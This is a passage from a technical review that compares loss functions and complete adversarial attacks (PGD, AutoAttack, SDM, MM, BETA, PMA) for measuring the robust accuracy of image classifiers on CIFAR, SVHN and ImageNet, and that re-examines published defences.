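| 1/255, 20 steps | 50.28% | 49.19% | 47.06% |
| 2/255, 20 steps | 49.36% | 48.48% | 46.43% |
| 4/255, 10 steps | 49.52% | 48.60% | 46.55% |

The order of the losses never changed on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN. But raising the step size from 0.003 to 2/255 improved the cross-entropy attack by 1.78 points, more than switching to the untargeted margin at the smaller step size would have. Comparing a well-tuned attack on one loss with a poorly tuned attack on another could easily reverse the result.

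They also varied ε, using a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) and a larger WideResNet-34.

| Network | ε | Cross-entropy | Untargeted margin | Nine targeted margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 67.90% | 68.06% | 67.20% |
| | 8/255 | 51.14% | 49.95% | 47.81% |
| | 12/255 | 45.53% | 43.85% | 40.91% |
| WideResNet-34 | 4/255 | 70.23% | 70.55% | 69.93% |
| | 8/255 | 53.69% | 53.89% | 51.62% |
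| | 12/255 | 46.76% | 46.24% | 43.08% |

Cross-entropy beat the untargeted margin on both networks at ε = 4/255 and on the WideResNet at 8/255, but by only 16 to 32 images. The targeted attack was the strongest in all six rows, and its lead over cross-entropy grew with ε, from 0.70 to 4.62 points on the ResNet-18. A larger perturbation set puts more rival classes within reach, which makes the choice of targets more important. Trying three rival classes instead of nine weakened the attack by at most 0.03 points at ε = 4/255, but by almost one point at 12/255.

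The figures for 12/255 look too high, possibly because the 20-step searches were too short to cross the larger set. Liu and colleagues attacked another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 500 steps of PGD and found that robust accuracy fell from 43.5% at 8/255 to 21.2% at 12/255. In the same tests, the relation between ε and the two losses was reversed. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin, beat PGD with cross-entropy by 1.06 points at 4/255 but lost to it by 1.46 points at 12/255, so no particular ε reliably favours cross-entropy.

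### Seven versions of the targeted margin

Gao and colleagues tested whether raw logits are the best scale for the targeted margin by comparing them with six rescaled versions on the CIFAR-10 test set, again with 20 steps. The last two columns compare each rescaled version with the raw logits, image by image.

| Version of the targeted margin | Successes out of 10,000 | Successes that raw logits missed | Raw-logit successes that it missed |
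|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 5,219 | – | – |
| Softmax probabilities | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Divided by the true class's logit | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Divided by the sum of the two logits | 5,165 | 5 | 59 |
| Divided by the range of all logits | 5,121 | 3 | 101 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Sigmoid of each logit | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

The rescaled versions do worse because the rescaling depends on the image, so part of each step goes to changing the denominator. The sigmoid version passes each logit separately through a curve that flattens for large values, so a true class with a large logit contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

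The results give little support for Gao and colleagues' suggestion to run several rescalings, because a second full attack with another version would add at most five images, or 0.05 points.

### The probability margin on 29 networks

Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about probabilities. They attacked 29 networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, using 100 steps each of untargeted PGD and untargeted APGD. With both attacks, the probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on every network.

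The size of the advantage varied by dataset. The table gives the median differences between the losses' PGD results, in percentage points of robust accuracy. A positive number means the loss named second was stronger.

| Dataset (networks) | Cross-entropy to logit margin | Logit margin to probability margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 (8) | 2.82 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet (11) | 0.19 | 1.39 |

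On the CIFAR datasets, replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss produced the large gain, and the choice between logits and probabilities mattered much less. On ImageNet, the choice between logits and probabilities mattered more. Cross-entropy beat the logit margin on three of the 11 ImageNet networks under PGD and on six under APGD, by at most 0.44 points. The probability margin beat the logit margin by 1.3 to 1.6 points on ten of the 11.

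Further tests suggest that the exact formula is not critical. Xie and colleagues multiplied the rival's probability by a weight β before subtracting the true class's probability, and tried values of β from 0.5 to 1.5 on six networks. With any β other than 1, the score no longer changes sign exactly where the prediction changes. Even so, β = 0.75 matched β = 1 or beat it by up to 0.13 points on all six networks, and every β tested beat the logit margin on the three ImageNet networks. A score can therefore guide an attack well even if its sign does not match the decision boundary, as long as the attack checks for success separately.

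Replacing the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel, made every loss weaker on those six networks. The probability margin still remained stronger than the logit margin, so the optimiser did not explain the result either.

A different search path removed most of the logit margin's disadvantage in plain PGD. The margin decomposition attack first follows only one of the two logits in the margin loss, then switches to the full loss. Xie and colleagues kept this procedure but replaced the logits with probabilities. On ImageNet, this gained 0.27 points on average, compared with 1.35 points for the same change in plain PGD.

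Cross-entropy did much better with rescaled logits. MIFPE, which applies cross-entropy to logits rescaled at every step, reduced accuracy further than the probability margin did on 28 of the 29 networks under the same 100-step PGD. Yu and colleagues also report that MIFPE outperforms ordinary cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Ordinary cross-entropy is therefore weak on these networks largely because of how it distributes its gradient among the rival classes, which the scale of the logits controls.

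### Why the two comparisons disagree

Gao's team found that raw logits beat probabilities, and Xie's team found the reverse. The disagreement is small on CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which both teams made the comparison. Probabilities lost by 47 images in 10,000 in Gao's study and won by fewer than 25 on eight of the ten networks in Xie's. The large advantage for probabilities appeared on ImageNet, where Gao's team did not test rescaling.

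The number of classes could explain the probability margin's advantage, which grows from ten classes to a hundred to a thousand. At each step, the untargeted logit margin uses only one of the nine rival classes on CIFAR-10 and one of the 999 on ImageNet, whereas the probability margin gives every rival some weight. However, the ImageNet networks also differ in architecture, training and ε (4/255 instead of 8/255), so the trend has several possible causes. Cross-entropy's typical deficit against the logit margin was smallest on the dataset with the most classes, contrary to what a simple theory would predict from an example that Robey and colleagues constructed. In that example, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats, cross-entropy favours the failed candidate more strongly as the number of classes grows.

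A better explanation may be whether the attack's target stays fixed. Before the attack succeeds, the probability margin raises the logits of other rival classes as well as the strongest one's. In a single untargeted search, this helps because another rival could still overtake the true class if the strongest one never can. When each rival has its own search, the other rivals are already covered, so raising their logits only detracts from raising the current target's. This would explain both results, but neither team tested it directly.

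Xie and colleagues ran a multi-target version of APGD with DLR, the logit margin and the probability margin, and the three losses came within 0.06 points of each other on every CIFAR-10 network. This doesn't show that fixing the target removes the differences between losses, because each figure is for a combination with their strongest single attack, which had already broken almost every breakable image. The same combination hid the differences between untargeted searches with these losses, which differed by up to 1.4 points on their own but finished within a few hundredths of a point of each other when combined.

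The type of network affects how well cross-entropy performs more than it affects the advantage of probabilities over logits. That advantage was almost the same for ImageNet networks of different designs, including convolutional networks and transformers. The exception was MixedNUTS, the combined classifier by Bai and colleagues, where the advantage was only 0.59 points. Cross-entropy was 7.8 points worse than the logit margin on MixedNUTS and 5.4 points worse on a related mixture for CIFAR-10.

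### Which images each attack breaks

Two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images, so Liu and colleagues compared PGD on cross-entropy with other attacks image by image, using six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed. PGD's failed versions of these images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than Carlini–Wagner's successful ones. The counts for two other networks were 192 and 202. Across all their comparisons, such images made up 1.5% to 3%.

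In these cases PGD reached a higher cross-entropy, on average, than the other attack but still failed to find a misclassification, much as in the pair of ten-class logits that the same team published. A longer search for high cross-entropy would not obviously have helped. The count is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers included every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded, even though PGD's loss may not have been higher on each one. Their comparison with FAB also exaggerates the difference in loss (0.201 on the ResNet-18). FAB looks for the smallest successful change, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, where cross-entropy is low.

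Images where only cross-entropy succeeds are just as common. On a ResNet-34, after 500 steps, the two attacks compared as follows:

| Outcome | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 54.71% |
| Only PGD on cross-entropy succeeds | 1.84% |
| Only the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds | 1.57% |

The overall success rates differ by 0.27 points, but the attacks disagree on 3.41% of the images. If the margin simply guided the search better, the middle row would be close to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses a different search procedure, which must cause some of the disagreement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Running both attacks would have broken 58.12% of the images, about 1.6 points more than the better attack alone.

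### SDM: several objectives in a fixed order

Liu and colleagues designed their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to avoid such failures. The goal is to maximize the probability margin, but they argue that optimizing it directly tends to trap the search in local optima. SDM instead runs in stages with different losses, and each stage starts from the image where the previous one ended.

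The opening stage lowers the true class's probability p_y. In each later stage n, the attack maximises a ratio. Until the attack succeeds, the ratio simplifies to

(p_s − p_y) / (p_s − p_(n) + ζ),

where p_s is the highest wrong-class probability, p_(n) is the n-th largest of all the probabilities, and ζ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative at this point, so the attack can raise the ratio either by closing the gap to the true class or by enlarging the denominator. Enlarging the denominator means pushing the n-th class down, which leaves more probability for the strongest rival. DLR works similarly, with logits instead of probabilities.

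Lowering p_y and raising −log p_y have the same gradient direction, so the first stage of SDM takes the same steps as PGD on cross-entropy. In stage 2, the second-largest probability is p_s itself until the attack succeeds, so the denominator is just ζ and the steps are those of the probability margin. SDM differs from both losses only from stage 3 onwards.

A 100-step attack consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage. The division into stages matters most when the attack has few steps. With ten steps in total, the success rate was 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points higher with five stages of two steps than with two stages of five. With 50 steps, the arrangements tested differed by less than 0.1 points.

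They tested SDM on ResNet-34 models, each trained with one of four kinds of adversarial training: the original method and three variants, MART, HAT and LOAT. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models, at ε = 8/255 with 500 steps. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | PGD on cross-entropy | APGD | Carlini–Wagner | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
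| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 74.7% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise SDM's gain of about five points over PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack had already achieved more than half of that gain, and SDM beat it by 1.5 to 2.6 points. The averages also don't show how much the gap between PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack depended on the training method. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were almost level on the network with the original adversarial training (56.55% and 56.28%), but PGD trailed by more than five points on the MART network (48.47% against 53.70%).

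The evidence for SDM is stronger when the attacks are compared image by image. On the ResNet-34 with the original training, SDM succeeded where PGD failed on 2.24% of the test images, which equals the difference between their overall success rates. To within rounding, SDM therefore succeeded on every image where PGD did. The same was true for APGD, with a difference of 1.51%.

In the paper's results, APGD was slightly stronger than SDM on CIFAR-10 from ε = 16/255 upwards and on CIFAR-100 from 20/255, where almost every attack succeeds. This contradicts the paper's claim that SDM performs best at every ε.

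On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, SDM beat PGD on all six networks tested, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack did worse than PGD on five of them, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. This agrees with the tests on RobustBench networks, where, on ImageNet, the logit margin lost most of its usual advantage over cross-entropy but the probability margin kept its advantage.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error and that other networks may need different ones. SDM also changes both the objective and the practice of switching objectives during a run, so its success could come from either change.

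### Switching losses during the attack

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested the effect of switching losses by itself. They attacked 25 RobustBench networks with 100 steps of PGD, using a fixed step size of ε/4 and no random start, so the results did not depend on chance. Some runs used one loss throughout, while others switched to a different loss after 50 steps and continued from the same image.

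Among the single losses, the margin loss left lower accuracy than cross-entropy on 22 of the 25 networks, the same accuracy on one and higher accuracy on two. The differences ranged from 1.16 points in favour of cross-entropy to 6.27 points in favour of the margin loss, so a test on a single network can mislead. DLR was weaker than the plain margin loss on all 25 networks.

Using cross-entropy first and then the margin loss beat using either loss alone on every network. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin loss to DLR barely helped, presumably because their gradients are similar. Adding DLR as a third stage after cross-entropy and the margin loss made little difference.

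The order of the losses also mattered. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than starting with the margin on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks. This fits the gradient analysis, in which cross-entropy first raises the logits of many rival classes and the margin then concentrates on the closest one. Switching also widened the search. Under a single loss, the distance between successive images shrank as the run went on, but it jumped when the loss was switched.

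Antoniou and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the losses on the CIFAR-10 networks. A weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin loss usually did about as well as one of its components and never matched switching. Running each loss for 50 steps from the original image, and counting the attack as successful if either run succeeded, worked better. It beat the better 100-step single loss by 0.77 points on average, about three quarters of the gain from switching. Most of the benefit therefore came from the two losses breaking different images, and the rest from letting the margin loss continue where cross-entropy had stopped. The experiments did not include two runs of the same loss from different random starts, which would have shown how much any second attempt helps.

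In independent RobustBench tests by Xie and colleagues, 100-step PGD with alternating losses left lower accuracy than 100-step PGD with the probability margin on 28 of 29 networks. The probability margin was the best single loss in their main comparison.

These results suggest that attacks that work in stages may succeed partly because they switch losses. The inventors of margin decomposition attribute its strength to avoiding imbalanced gradients, but it also switches losses partway through. When Antoniou and colleagues gave their alternating attack the same step-size schedule, it was stronger than margin decomposition on 13 of 15 networks, even though each of its losses can suffer from imbalanced gradients. Switching may also explain part of the success of SDM, which begins with the steps of cross-entropy and continues with those of a margin.

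## Benchmark comparisons of complete attacks: accuracy and cost

In practice, testers run complete attacks, which take computing time and each have their own score, step sizes, starting points, rival classes and stopping rule. Researchers usually compare a new attack with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020. How impressive a result looks therefore depends on which attacks AutoAttack contains and how close its estimate comes to the true robust accuracy.

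### AutoAttack and how it became the reference

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because testers had to tune their attacks to each new defence and often did so badly. All its settings are fixed. The standard version runs these attacks in order and skips any image that an earlier one has already broken:

| Component | Method | Score | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Self-adjusting PGD, untargeted | Cross-entropy | 100 steps |
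| Targeted APGD | The same search against each of nine rival classes | Targeted DLR | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Search for the smallest change that causes a mistake, with nine rivals | Linear estimate of the boundary between two classes | 900 steps |
| Square | Random search that needs no gradients | The network's outputs | 5,000 queries |

In AutoAttack, targeted APGD maximizes a rescaled margin, and FAB estimates where the logits of the true class and a rival class become equal. Comparing a margin-based attack with AutoAttack therefore largely means comparing two ways of using the margin.

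DLR was chosen over the plain margin loss after tests on 43 defended networks. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. In the tests by Antoniou and colleagues, DLR was always the weaker loss. The results probably differ because of the networks, since the 2020 set included several defences that distorted the gradient. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of APGD with DLR, each with a fixed rival class, left lower accuracy than five untargeted restarts, by as much as 12.48 points.

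AutoAttack became the reference attack after Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks with it. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of a result obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

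### What the minimum-margin attack achieves in 3% of the time

Gao and colleagues timed their minimum-margin (MM) attack and two versions of AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks that they had adversarially trained with PGD. The version they call "AA" uses untargeted forms of DLR and FAB, while the targeted version matches the standard AutoAttack described above. The table gives robust accuracy, with the time in seconds in brackets.

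| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% (60) | 26.45% (60) | 57.68% (166) |
| Untargeted AutoAttack | 46.43% (3,885) | 23.07% (2,187) | 48.44% (11,146) |
| Targeted AutoAttack | 46.12% (5,970) | 22.53% (2,967) | 47.36% (25,116) |
| MM3 | 46.69% (126) | 22.98% (91) | 49.15% (332) |
| MM5 | 46.34% (182) | 22.72% (137) | 48.69% (587) |
| MM+ | 46.11% (1,421) | 22.53% (746) | 47.29% (4,431) |

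The paper's main claim is that the MM attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. That figure is for MM3, the three-rival version, against untargeted AutoAttack. Compared with targeted AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, MM3 takes 2% of the time and leaves accuracy 0.57 points higher. MM+ matches targeted AutoAttack in 24% of the time. On a larger network, a WideResNet-34, both attacks reduced accuracy to 49.82%, but MM+ took three hours and targeted AutoAttack just over eleven. MM3 reduced it to 50.26% in 13 minutes.

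MM3 came a little closer to targeted AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, with a gap of 0.45 points, but the gap on SVHN was 1.79 points. Trying only three rivals probably explains less than half of the SVHN gap, and the shorter searches probably explain more. In the earlier fixed-step tests, going from three rivals to nine lowered SVHN accuracy by 0.61 points, whereas going from MM3 to MM+, which also raises the steps per rival from 20 to 100, lowered it by 1.86. MM5 is a good compromise on the two CIFAR datasets, where it beat untargeted AutoAttack while taking only 5% to 6% as long.

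These ratios depend on the network, because AutoAttack runs each component only on the images for which all earlier components failed. Gao and colleagues calculate that if every attack failed on every image, targeted AutoAttack would take 139 times as long as MM3, compared with 47 times in the CIFAR-10 test. MM3's relative speed advantage should therefore grow as networks become more robust.

The table understates PGD's strength. The paper gives the step size here as 2/255, but PGD's result matches the earlier figure for a step of 0.003. With the larger step, PGD would have been about 3.2 points from targeted AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 instead of 5.0.

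### How much of the saving comes from the margin

When Gao and colleagues ran the components of untargeted AutoAttack separately on CIFAR-10, FAB took 2,181 seconds and Square took 3,768, while the two forms of APGD took about 300 each. Much of the MM attack's time saving comes from having no counterpart to FAB or Square. Dropping those two components from AutoAttack would save that time without changing the score.

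A fairer comparison for MM+ would be targeted APGD alone, which also runs for 100 steps on each of nine target classes. The 2022 comparison omits it, but Croce and Hein had reported its results separately. On 19 of their 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, targeted APGD alone came within 0.30 points of the full AutoAttack.

Robey and colleagues compared BETA, which attacks each incorrect class separately, with targeted APGD and AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks. They gave BETA and targeted APGD 30 steps per incorrect class and AutoAttack its usual 100 steps.

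| Attack | Smallest gap to AutoAttack | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETA | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The gaps are in percentage points of robust accuracy. BETA gave nearly the same result as AutoAttack and was 5.11 times faster on average. However, targeted APGD equalled or beat BETA on every network. It used the same number of steps, which suggests that it would have taken about as long.

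The two attacks use different scores and optimisers, but their results never differed by more than 0.13 percentage points, or 13 test images. This supports attacking each rival's margin separately but gives no reason to prefer BETA's unscaled margin to DLR.

### Networks trained against PGD

Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD with cross-entropy. Such networks may resist that attack better than other attacks, which would make cross-entropy look worse than it is. This can be checked because Gao and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples generated with the untargeted margin loss. The table gives the robust accuracy of this network and the one trained with cross-entropy.

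| Attack | Trained on cross-entropy examples | Trained on margin-loss examples |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 51.14% | 51.47% |
| PGD on the untargeted margin loss | 49.95% | 53.26% |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 46.77% |
| MM with nine rivals (MM9) | 46.21% | 45.36% |
| Targeted AutoAttack | 46.12% | 45.26% |

The margin loss was stronger than cross-entropy by 1.19 points against the network trained on cross-entropy examples, but weaker by 1.79 points against the one trained on margin-loss examples. Each network better resisted the loss it was trained against, so the usual advantage of the untargeted margin over cross-entropy must come partly from the choice of test networks. The attacks that treat each rival class separately stayed well ahead on both networks, so that choice is less likely to explain their advantage.

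In the same results, the network trained on margin-loss examples is slightly more robust than the other under MM3, but 0.86 points less robust under targeted AutoAttack and also less robust under the nine-rival MM attack. MM3's results differ from targeted AutoAttack's by 0.57 points on one network and 1.51 on the other, enough to reverse their order. A tester comparing defences should therefore use more than three rivals, even if three are enough for tracking a single network during training.

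### The probability margin attack

The probability margin attack (PMA) of Xie and colleagues takes 100 steps from a random start, in two stages. For about the first 25 steps, it uses only one of the two terms of the probability margin as its loss, either raising the probability of the most likely wrong class or lowering that of the true class. For the rest, it uses the full probability margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero along a cosine curve, so the search goes from broad to fine twice. The attack keeps the image with the highest loss.

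If a tester runs PMA several times, the opening stage alternates between the two terms. The standard attack is a single run because, with 100 steps in total, one long run beat two or five shorter ones on all six networks tested. According to the published pseudocode, a single run always begins by lowering the true class's probability, which produces the same steps as maximizing cross-entropy. Standard PMA therefore switches losses after a quarter of its steps, much like the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues.

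This procedure contributes much of PMA's strength. On the study's ten CIFAR-10 networks, PMA lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.76 points more than plain PGD with the same probability margin, while changing the score alone had a much smaller effect. On the 11 ImageNet networks, the procedure lowered robust accuracy by 0.61 points, less than half the reduction from changing the score.

Across all 29 networks, PMA left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on two, the same accuracy on one, and higher accuracy on 26, by at most 0.37 points. Xie and colleagues say PMA left lower accuracy on three CIFAR-10 networks, but their figures show a tie on one of them. In their timing test on an ImageNet transformer, PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds. This 3% is for the version of PMA that comes close to standard AutoAttack in accuracy, unlike the 3% reported for the MM attack.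 PGD on cross-entropy took 766 seconds in the same test.

Nobody has yet shown which of the new attacks is best. The papers that introduced the MM attack, BETA and PMA each compare their own attack with AutoAttack, but none compares it with either of the other two.

### How much a second attack adds, and a seventeenth

Xie and colleagues next paired PMA with one other attack at a time, counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded. Targeted APGD was the best partner, and they call this pair PMA+. PMA+ reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, and took about a quarter of the time. Its published CIFAR-10 figures are within 0.01 points of those for PMA plus targeted APGD with the DLR loss, which is AutoAttack's second component. PMA+ therefore mostly supplements AutoAttack's main attack rather than replacing it.

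These differences are only 2 to 15 images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. A second run of AutoAttack from different random starts might also find a few more adversarial examples, but the paper reports no such run. It would be safer to say that PMA+ uses less computation to match AutoAttack than to say that it is meaningfully more accurate.

They then built a cascade of 17 attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, starting with PMA and adding the others one by one. On nine of the ten networks, the full cascade left accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's. On the tenth, a classifier that mixes a robust network with a more accurate one, the gap was 0.99 points (67.07% against AutoAttack's 68.06%), so AutoAttack had missed at least 99 adversarial examples there. The cascade's figure is still an upper bound, and a different kind of attack might lower it again.

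The paper concludes that the results from one attack and from 17 differ by less than 1% on these networks. That is true of AutoAttack and the cascade, but PMA alone left accuracy at 68.43% on the mixed classifier, 1.36 points above the cascade. On the other nine networks, PMA was within 0.28 points of the cascade and PMA+ was within 0.08.

Adding PGD on cross-entropy to PMA broke at most three more images on any of the ten networks, while adding targeted APGD on DLR broke between 5 and 52 more. On networks like these, a separate cross-entropy attack adds almost nothing after a strong margin-based attack. However, PMA itself begins by following the cross-entropy direction, so the result does not show that cross-entropy is useless for starting an attack.

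### A million images

Fast attacks make much larger tests possible. Xie and colleagues assembled a million images, called CC1M, from a public collection of captioned web pictures. They removed missing images, meaningless images and statistical outliers. The images had no ImageNet labels, so they used each network's prediction for the unaltered image as the correct answer and counted any change of prediction as a successful attack. They call the share of unchanged predictions "relative robustness".

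At the speeds measured in the timing test, PMA would need about 20 hours per network for the million images, and AutoAttack about 26 days. The team ran PMA on all of them but AutoAttack on only 10,000. Relative robustness on the five networks was 0.10 to 0.76 points lower under AutoAttack than under PMA. It was 3.56 to 11.86 points higher under PGD on cross-entropy than under PMA, so PMA kept most of its usual advantage on unfamiliar images.

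The networks' relative robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M. A likely cause is that many CC1M images show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, so the network's original prediction has a small margin and a small perturbation can change it. The paper presents the drop as a gap between small and large evaluations, but the number of images cannot explain it, since a random sample of 10,000 CC1M images would give nearly the same percentage as the full million.

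### RobustBench and AttackBench

RobustBench lists each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it. Its two leading CIFAR-100 entries show how much these figures can differ.

| Network | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with an added operation, MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

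For the first network, the improvement came from MALT, which uses gradients to choose its rival classes, and amounts to a single image. PMA+ gives 42.63%, lower than either listed figure. The attacks' results are so close that the true value may not be far below them.

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to raise the second network's robustness by 2.11 points. The lower figure came from APGD with a substitute gradient, which is used when some operation in a defence blocks or distorts the gradient. The tester replaces that operation with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, but keeps the original when checking whether the attack succeeds. With this correction, the apparent gain disappeared. The attack had been following a faulty gradient, and computing a different score through the same gradient would not necessarily have fixed the error.

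RobustBench ranks defences, whereas AttackBench ranks attacks. Cinà and colleagues gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same budget of 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward passes combined. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack had found. They then scored each attack by its "optimality",

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy before any attack and A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. A* is the same area when every image counts as broken at the smallest distance any attack achieved, and ε₀ is the distance at which that combined curve reaches zero. If ρ·ε₀ is 9, A* is 4 and A is 4.5, the attack's optimality is 4.5/5, or 90%. An attack that always matched the best known result would reach 100%, and none did.

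Under ℓ∞ limits, targeted APGD, which uses the targeted DLR score, ranked first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Untargeted APGD on cross-entropy nearly matched it on CIFAR-10, at 97.5%. The measure averages over all distances, so it can hide a difference at 8/255, but it shows no sign of a general weakness in cross-entropy on those five networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a logit difference, yet it was among the five worst ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, at 62.5%, and took more than three times as long as targeted APGD.

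On ImageNet, one implementation of untargeted APGD reached 97% using DLR, while the original implementation reached 39.1% using cross-entropy. Some difference between the implementations other than the loss probably contributed, because the gap is far larger than any that researchers have found by changing only the loss on similar networks. A basic form of PGD, which conventionally uses cross-entropy, reached 98% in the same test.

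Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) restate these findings in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and again place APGD among the few attacks that lead consistently. They stress how much the implementation matters. In one software library, APGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 26%. For attacks limited by total pixel change, the 2024 study had traced this result to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes. A default setting can therefore matter far more than the choice between cross-entropy and a margin.

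### Can one criterion replace a varied set of attacks?

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, PMA and BETA each come within a few tenths of a percentage point of much larger sets of attacks.

The argument for combining different attacks comes from less typical networks. For each component of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein reported the largest gap between it and the best component on any network. The gap was 12 points for targeted APGD, 89 for cross-entropy APGD, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. Targeted APGD was therefore by far the safest single choice, but 12 points is still a serious error. Square was the best component on the network where targeted APGD fell 12 points behind, which suggests that the gradients there were misleading.

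Square also did best on MNIST, where it beat targeted APGD by 0.6 to 5.6 points on eight of nine networks and tied on the ninth. A gradient search can stop at a local optimum whatever score it follows, and a search without gradients can still succeed in those cases. Combining attacks that break different images also helps. On two CIFAR-10 defences, the four components together lowered accuracy about two points more than the best one alone.

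Some defences add randomness, so the same image can produce different outputs. Croce and Hein attacked nine such networks with untargeted losses, averaging 20 gradients at every step. Cross-entropy beat DLR on all nine, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They did not test the plain margin on these networks, but the result shows that a score based on logit differences is not always the better choice.

A tester could reasonably use PMA or MM5 while developing a standard adversarially trained network, and PMA+ or MM+ to compute the published accuracy. If the network is randomised or contains operations that distort its gradient, trying a different kind of search or correcting the gradient is a better use of time than trying another version of the margin.

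## Reports on individual defences: where cross-entropy misled and where margins did

Switching from cross-entropy to a margin changes measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points on most adversarially trained networks, but by 20 points or more on some published defences, enough to turn an apparent advance into a failure. The causes differ between defences, and in some well-known cases the problem was not the score.

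### Six defences that resisted cross-entropy

When Croce and Hein re-tested published defences, they ran APGD on cross-entropy and on DLR separately. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with ordinary adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Defence | ε | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
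| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 8/255 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 8/255 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 8/255 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 8/255 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 8/255 | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 0.031 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
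| Ordinary adversarial training | 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

The four defences from bilateral to sensible adversarial training look 12 to 27 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under cross-entropy, but are 7 to 15 points less robust under targeted DLR. For three of the four, switching from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR lowered the accuracy more than then targeting rival classes one at a time. The untargeted DLR attack also had five restarts, while cross-entropy had one run, but extra starts alone rarely produce gaps this large on such networks.

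On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, cross-entropy failed because of rounding. This did not mislead Atzmon and colleagues, whose own figure was close to the DLR result. Croce and Hein do not diagnose the network by Pang and colleagues separately. Cross-entropy lowered that network's accuracy by only four points while DLR lowered it to zero, which would also fit a rounding failure. On the other four defences, cross-entropy fails for a different reason, which also makes the plain margin loss fail.

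### GAIRAT: the same loss with larger logits

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes GAIRAT, a training method that counts how many PGD steps each training image withstands before the network misclassifies it. The method gives small weights to the losses of images that are hard to attack, so training concentrates on the vulnerable ones.

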